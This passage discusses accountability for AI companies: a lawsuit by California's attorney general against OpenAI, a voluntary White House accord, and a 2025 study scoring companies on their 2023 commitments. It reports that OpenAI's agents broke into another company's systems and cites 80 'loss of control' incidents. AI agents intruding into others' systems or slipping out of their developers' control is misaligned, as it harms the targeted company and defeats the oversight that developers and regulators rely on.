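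Governments can also sue. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a case against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over documents it would never show an evaluator, but it usually comes after the harm. Bonta's office also had a less adversarial way to get information, through its 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

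### Voluntary promises to governments

In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. The accord is voluntary, so it depends on companies wanting to keep their word or fearing embarrassment if they don't.

An earlier set of promises gives some idea of how well this works. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, checking their public disclosures against specific criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

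The method can underrate a company that protects its weights well but doesn't say how. Embedded evaluators could help by checking security measures that a company has good reason to keep secret. The method can also overrate companies. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and a year later its agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI may have kept most of its 2023 promises, but they did not require it to stop building models it couldn't control.
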